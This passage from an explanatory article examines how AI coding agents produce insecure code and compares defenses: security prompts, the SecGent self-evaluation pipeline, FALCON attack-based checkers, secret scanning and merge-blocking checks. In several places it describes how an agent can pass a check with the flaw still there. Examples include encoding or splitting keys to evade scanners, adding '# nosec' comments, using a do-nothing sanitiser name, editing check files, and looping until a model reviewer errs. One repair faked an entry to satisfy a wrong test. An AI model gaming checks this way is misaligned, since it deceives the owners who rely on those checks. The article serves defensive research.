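| SecGent | 93.3% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

These percentages imply that, out of 240 attempts, the security prompt cut working but insecure programs from 18 to two. But only three more attempts produced code that was both working and secure, because 13 fewer produced working code at all. This is the same tradeoff as on SusVibes, with a newer model and much easier tasks. Trying again didn't help much either, since with the functional prompt, six of the 48 tasks had no secure solution in any of the five attempts.

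Overly strict security checks can break a feature, as happened in one CWEval task. The program has to store values from a user in an HTTP header, one of the lines that a web server sends before a page. An attacker can add extra header lines by including a line break in a value. Al Mamun and Uddin gave the model Qwen3-Coder-30B a general security instruction and a list of possible weaknesses. The model's program blocked line breaks, but in four of five attempts it also accepted only a single language code, such as `en-US`, so it rejected `en-US, en;q=0.9`, a valid list of preferred languages.

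Prompts work best on unstated requirements, where the model has learned the rule but doesn't apply it. The replay and copying experiments showed that prompts can also make agents somewhat less likely to remove a security control or copy a bug. But a prompt doesn't check the code, so an agent can accept an instruction and still deliver code that violates it.

### How SecGent evaluates its own code

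SecGent tries to supply missing knowledge without making the model cautious about everything. It works in four steps:

1. It looks for the weaknesses that matter for the task. A task description says what to build and rarely names a danger, so a model first writes an insecure version of the program and explains what is wrong with it. SecGent compares this text with 944 of MITRE's weakness descriptions, takes the 20 closest and has a model choose the best five.
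2. A testing agent writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists. It therefore can't adapt the tests to mistakes in the code.
3. A coding agent writes the program. It sees the five descriptions but not the tests.
4. If a test fails, the coding agent sees the error and may try up to two repairs. SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes a test that the current version fails and still passes everything that version passed.

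The invented insecure program makes the search more accurate. The five chosen descriptions included the right weakness for 89% of CWEval's 119 tasks, compared with 47% for a search of MITRE's original descriptions using only the task description.

Most of the improvement from SecGent came before any test ran. On all 119 tasks, Sonnet 5.5 wrote working, secure code 81.2% of the time from a plain prompt, 89.4% with SecGent's weakness descriptions and instructions, and 92.1% with repairs as well. Across five models, 71 of the 291 repairs that SecGent kept turned a broken or insecure program into one that was both working and secure. Of those 71, 66 started from a program that didn't work, so the self-evaluation mostly fixed broken features and rarely fixed a security flaw in working code.

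Eleven of the repairs made a good program worse, mostly because the model had written a bad test. One task was to list the contents of a folder, and the test wrongly expected the folder's own name to appear in the list. The original program was correct, but the repair added a made-up entry to satisfy the test.

CWEval suits SecGent well because each of the benchmark's short tasks is built around a weakness from MITRE's list. Al Mamun and Uddin haven't tried SecGent on whole projects, where an agent could also copy an unsafe pattern from other files.

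### During the run: four ways to check a repair

FALCON, which attacks a program and judges the recorded result, can guide an agent's repairs as well as a model's training. Le and colleagues compared it with three other checkers on CWEval. GPT-5.4-mini wrote each program, received the checker's findings and revised the program over up to five rounds. Hidden tests then measured how many programs were both working and secure. Changes are in percentage points:

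| Checker | How it judges the program | Change in share it called secure | Change in joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | Runs attacks and examines what happened | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | Searches the code for known unsafe patterns | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Model judge | Reads the code and gives a verdict | +16.0 | 0 |
| Attacker-written tests | Runs tests with answers that a model predicted | +11.8 | −1.7 |

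With FALCON, the joint pass rate rose from 61.3% to 86.6%, and in similar runs most of the improvement came in the first two rounds. The loss with attacker-written tests was only two tasks, so it is safer to conclude that those tests didn't help than that they did harm. The model judge's advice made no net difference, because six more Python programs passed the hidden tests but four fewer C++ programs and two fewer Go programs did.

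### How a check can report false progress

In a repair loop, the agent keeps changing a program until the checker reports no flaws. That result can mean that the flaw is gone or that the checker missed it, and the agent can't tell which from the result alone. Each additional round is another chance for the checker to miss a flaw.

Le and colleagues measured such mistakes separately on CWEval programs with known answers. When GPT-5.2 read the source code, it approved 28% of the unsafe cases. Suppose an agent rewrites an unsafe program four times without removing the flaw, and each version has a 28% chance of approval. The chance that at least one of the five versions gets through is:

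`1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 0.81`

The true figure is probably lower, because a judge tends to give similar code the same verdict. But the loop stops at the first approval, so it selects for code that the judge wrongly approves.

GPT-5.2 also flagged half of the safe cases. In a repair loop, each false alarm makes the agent rewrite sound code, which it may break. Attacker-written tests cause similar damage when the model predicts the wrong answer, as with SecGent's folder test.

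The gain measured with CodeQL was real but small, because CodeQL misses most unsafe programs. Le and colleagues also warn that a superficial rewrite can stop a static analyser from flagging unsafe code. In the order lookup, for example, an agent could pass the customer's name through a function called `clean_name` that returns it unchanged. An analyser that recognises safeguards by their names might not flag this, although the attack would still work.

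A check that runs an attack is harder to fool, because the agent has to make that attack fail. The agent could block only the string that FALCON tried, but FALCON writes new attack scripts in each round. FALCON's main weakness is that it can miss vulnerabilities by not trying the right attacks. When GPT-5.4 attacked its own CWEval programs, it found a violation in 20% of the tasks with one script per task and in 40% with 10 to 20. Telling the attacker the correct type of weakness didn't help, which fits the small benefit of naming the weakness on SusVibes.

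FALCON's fixed rules also cover only some types of flaw. They cover SQL injection but not hard-coded secrets or missing certificate checks, so they could catch only one of the three flaws in the unsafe order lookup. The other two would at best reach the language model that judges unclear cases.

The gains were much smaller on whole projects. When Le and colleagues added FALCON to three harnesses and ran four models on SusVibes, the joint pass rate rose by 3.2 to 5.0 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, it went from 20.3% to 25.3%, which left almost two thirds of the working code insecure. An attack on a large project may first have to create accounts, files or a database, and if the script does this incorrectly, FALCON can't use the result to judge whether the code is secure.

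Unlike the more specific security prompts, FALCON didn't reduce functionality on average. The share of working code on SusVibes rose slightly for every model. One likely reason is that the agent learns exactly which input caused the problem and what happened, so it can fix that case without restricting everything else. This kind of check examines only how the program behaves, so it works whether the model didn't know the rule or copied the flaw from another file.

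Earlier research was more favourable to self-review. Tony and colleagues tried several prompting techniques on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The most promising had the model criticise its own code and then improve it. But the study scored the results with static analysers, so it didn't measure whether attacks on the revised code would still work.

### Before acceptance: keeping secrets out

A secret scanner searches a project's files and version history for strings that look like passwords or keys. A basic scanner finds a secret only after somebody has uploaded it, when an attacker may already have copied it.

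Push protection does the same search earlier, when a programmer or agent sends commits to the shared server. If the server finds a likely key, it refuses the upload, so the key never reaches the public project. To get the upload accepted, the sender has to remove the key from the version history as well as the current files.

The system usually lets the sender override the refusal, for instance by declaring the string a test key. An agent with its owner's permissions may be able to do this too. It could also get past the scanner by splitting the key into two strings or converting it to Base64, and the program would run as before. A default signing secret such as `dev-secret` would get past the scanner unchanged.

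It is unclear how many leaks push protection prevents. GitGuardian's counts cover only secrets that reached public projects, and Sakib and colleagues didn't measure push protection separately from other checks.

An agent pastes a key into the code because the program needs one to run. Scanning doesn't address that need, but a credential store lets the program run without a key in its code. When the program starts, it proves its identity to the store, for example with a certificate from the company that hosts it. The store checks what the program may do and returns a token that works only for those actions and expires after perhaps an hour. The program then requests another.

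If an agent pastes such a token into the source code, the tests pass at first, but the feature breaks once the token expires, and an ordinary functional test can then reveal the shortcut. A leaked token is also useful to an attacker for only an hour or so, while Toyota's exposed key worked for five years.

Research systems go further and tie permissions to what the agent is doing. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes one called PORTICO, which cancels an agent's permission as soon as it finishes the subtask that needed it. The agent can't use access left over from one subtask to get around an obstacle in the next.

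These methods also have gaps. Some services issue only permanent keys, and a program can still print a key that it fetched from a store. If the store doesn't work on the test machine, it becomes another control blocking the feature, and the agent may paste in a key to get past it, as some programmers do.

### Before acceptance: checks that block a merge

On GitHub and similar services, a project's owner can require checks to pass before a change is merged into the main version. When the agent submits a change, the service runs the functional tests, a static analyser and a secret scanner on separate machines. If a required check fails, the service blocks the merge. The owner can also require a person's approval.

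If a security check outside the agent has to pass before the task counts as done, the agent can't skip the check or misreport the result, as it could if it ran the check itself.

The files that define the checks are often in the same project as the code, so an agent may be able to weaken a check in the same change that the check is meant to test. The project's owner can require a person to approve any edit to those files. Many analysers also ignore lines with a special comment, such as `# nosec` in Bandit. Programmers need these comments to silence false alarms, but an agent can use them to silence a warning about a real flaw.

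| Check | How code can pass with the flaw still there |
|---|---|
| Static analyser | The agent rewrites the code so that no rule matches, or marks the line to be ignored |
| Secret scanner | The agent splits or encodes the key, or uses a default with no known format |
| Model reviewer | The agent revises the code until the reviewer makes a mistake |
| Model-written tests | The code returns the answer that a wrong test expects |
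| Executed attacks | The code stops the attacks tried but not others |

An agent can do this unintentionally by trying changes until the check passes. Le and colleagues' results suggest using different checks during the run and before the merge. If an agent has spent five rounds satisfying one analyser, another pass from that analyser adds little evidence that the code is secure, but an attack the agent hasn't seen can still reveal a flaw.

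A merge block can catch a flaw from any cause, provided the check can detect it. The block can also put pressure on the agent, so it works best when the agent can hand the problem to a person instead of finding a way past the check.

### Warnings for human programmers

Researchers had tried similar remedies on human programmers years earlier. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) changed PyCrypto, a Python cryptography library, to warn programmers about unsafe choices. If a program used ECB mode, for example, the library printed a message that gave the line of code, explained the risk and offered safe code to replace it. The message appeared when the program ran, and the programmer could turn it off.

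The researchers recruited 53 programmers with an average of about 16 years' experience and assigned them to the normal or the changed library. The programmers had to encrypt some text and store a key in a password-protected file. In the group with the changed library, the warning appeared 11 times, and in eight of those cases (73%) the final code was secure. In the other group, 22 solutions would have triggered the warning, and only one became secure.

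The sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The participants also had a reason to care about security, because the instructions mentioned that the app's users might have their devices seized and hacked. The warnings didn't stop people from finishing the tasks. Their main limit was that they appeared for only half of the insecure solutions in that group. Gorski and colleagues hadn't written warnings for fixed initialisation vectors, for example.

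A library's warning could work for agents too, since they read what their programs print. In the study by Kozak and colleagues, agents that got an explanation and a suggested fix corrected their insecure actions about as often as these programmers did.

### Safer examples to copy

Felix Fischer had earlier traced unsafe snippets into Android apps. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to recognise unsafe cryptographic code and used it to add warnings to unsafe snippets on Stack Overflow, along with links to safe snippets for the same purpose. If a user copied an unsafe snippet anyway, a reminder appeared. Of the unsafe examples, 99.37% had a secure alternative somewhere on the site.

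The researchers gave 27 people, mostly students, an hour for five programming tasks. Sixteen used the changed site and 11 used the ordinary one. When the task was to create an encryption key, 85% of the solutions from the group using the changed site were secure, compared with 40% from the other group. When the task was to make an app accept only one server's certificate, the figures were 77% and 33%. The two groups delivered working code about equally often.

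Everyone on the changed site saw the warnings, yet this group copied unsafe snippets as often, relative to safe ones, as the other group. The groups differed in what they did next, with those on the changed site tending to discard the unsafe snippets and paste safe ones into their programs. Fischer and colleagues think the reminder caused this, but they didn't test each change separately. People seldom clicked on the recommended links, which led to only 10% of their visits to safe posts.

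The labels also didn't always prevent insecure code. In one task, every insecure solution came from a snippet clearly marked as unsafe. In another, four people used unsafe snippets that the network had wrongly recommended, so a false "safe" label can itself lead to insecure code.

### Warning the programmer or making the safe way easier

A warning helps only if a tool detects the flaw and the reader acts on the message. Making the safe way the easiest can protect even a programmer who never thinks about security. Gorski and colleagues compared their results with earlier studies and noted that well-designed libraries and good documentation had helped people write code that was both working and secure, while the warnings improved only security.

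However, an easy safe method doesn't help people who never look for it, as the Bonn students showed with Spring's password function. They may need to be asked or warned. A safe default avoids the problem. If Java's library chose a secure mode whenever a programmer wrote `Cipher.getInstance("AES")`, programmers would avoid ECB without having to know about it.

An agent copies mainly from the project it is working on, so fixing unsafe code there serves the same purpose as improving snippets on Stack Overflow. When a security control blocks the feature, the simplest remedy may be to keep the control and fix whatever causes it to block the feature. The shop owner can put a dummy payment key in the test machine's settings and have the machine trust the test server's certificate. The safe order lookup then passes both tests as written, so the agent has no error to fix.
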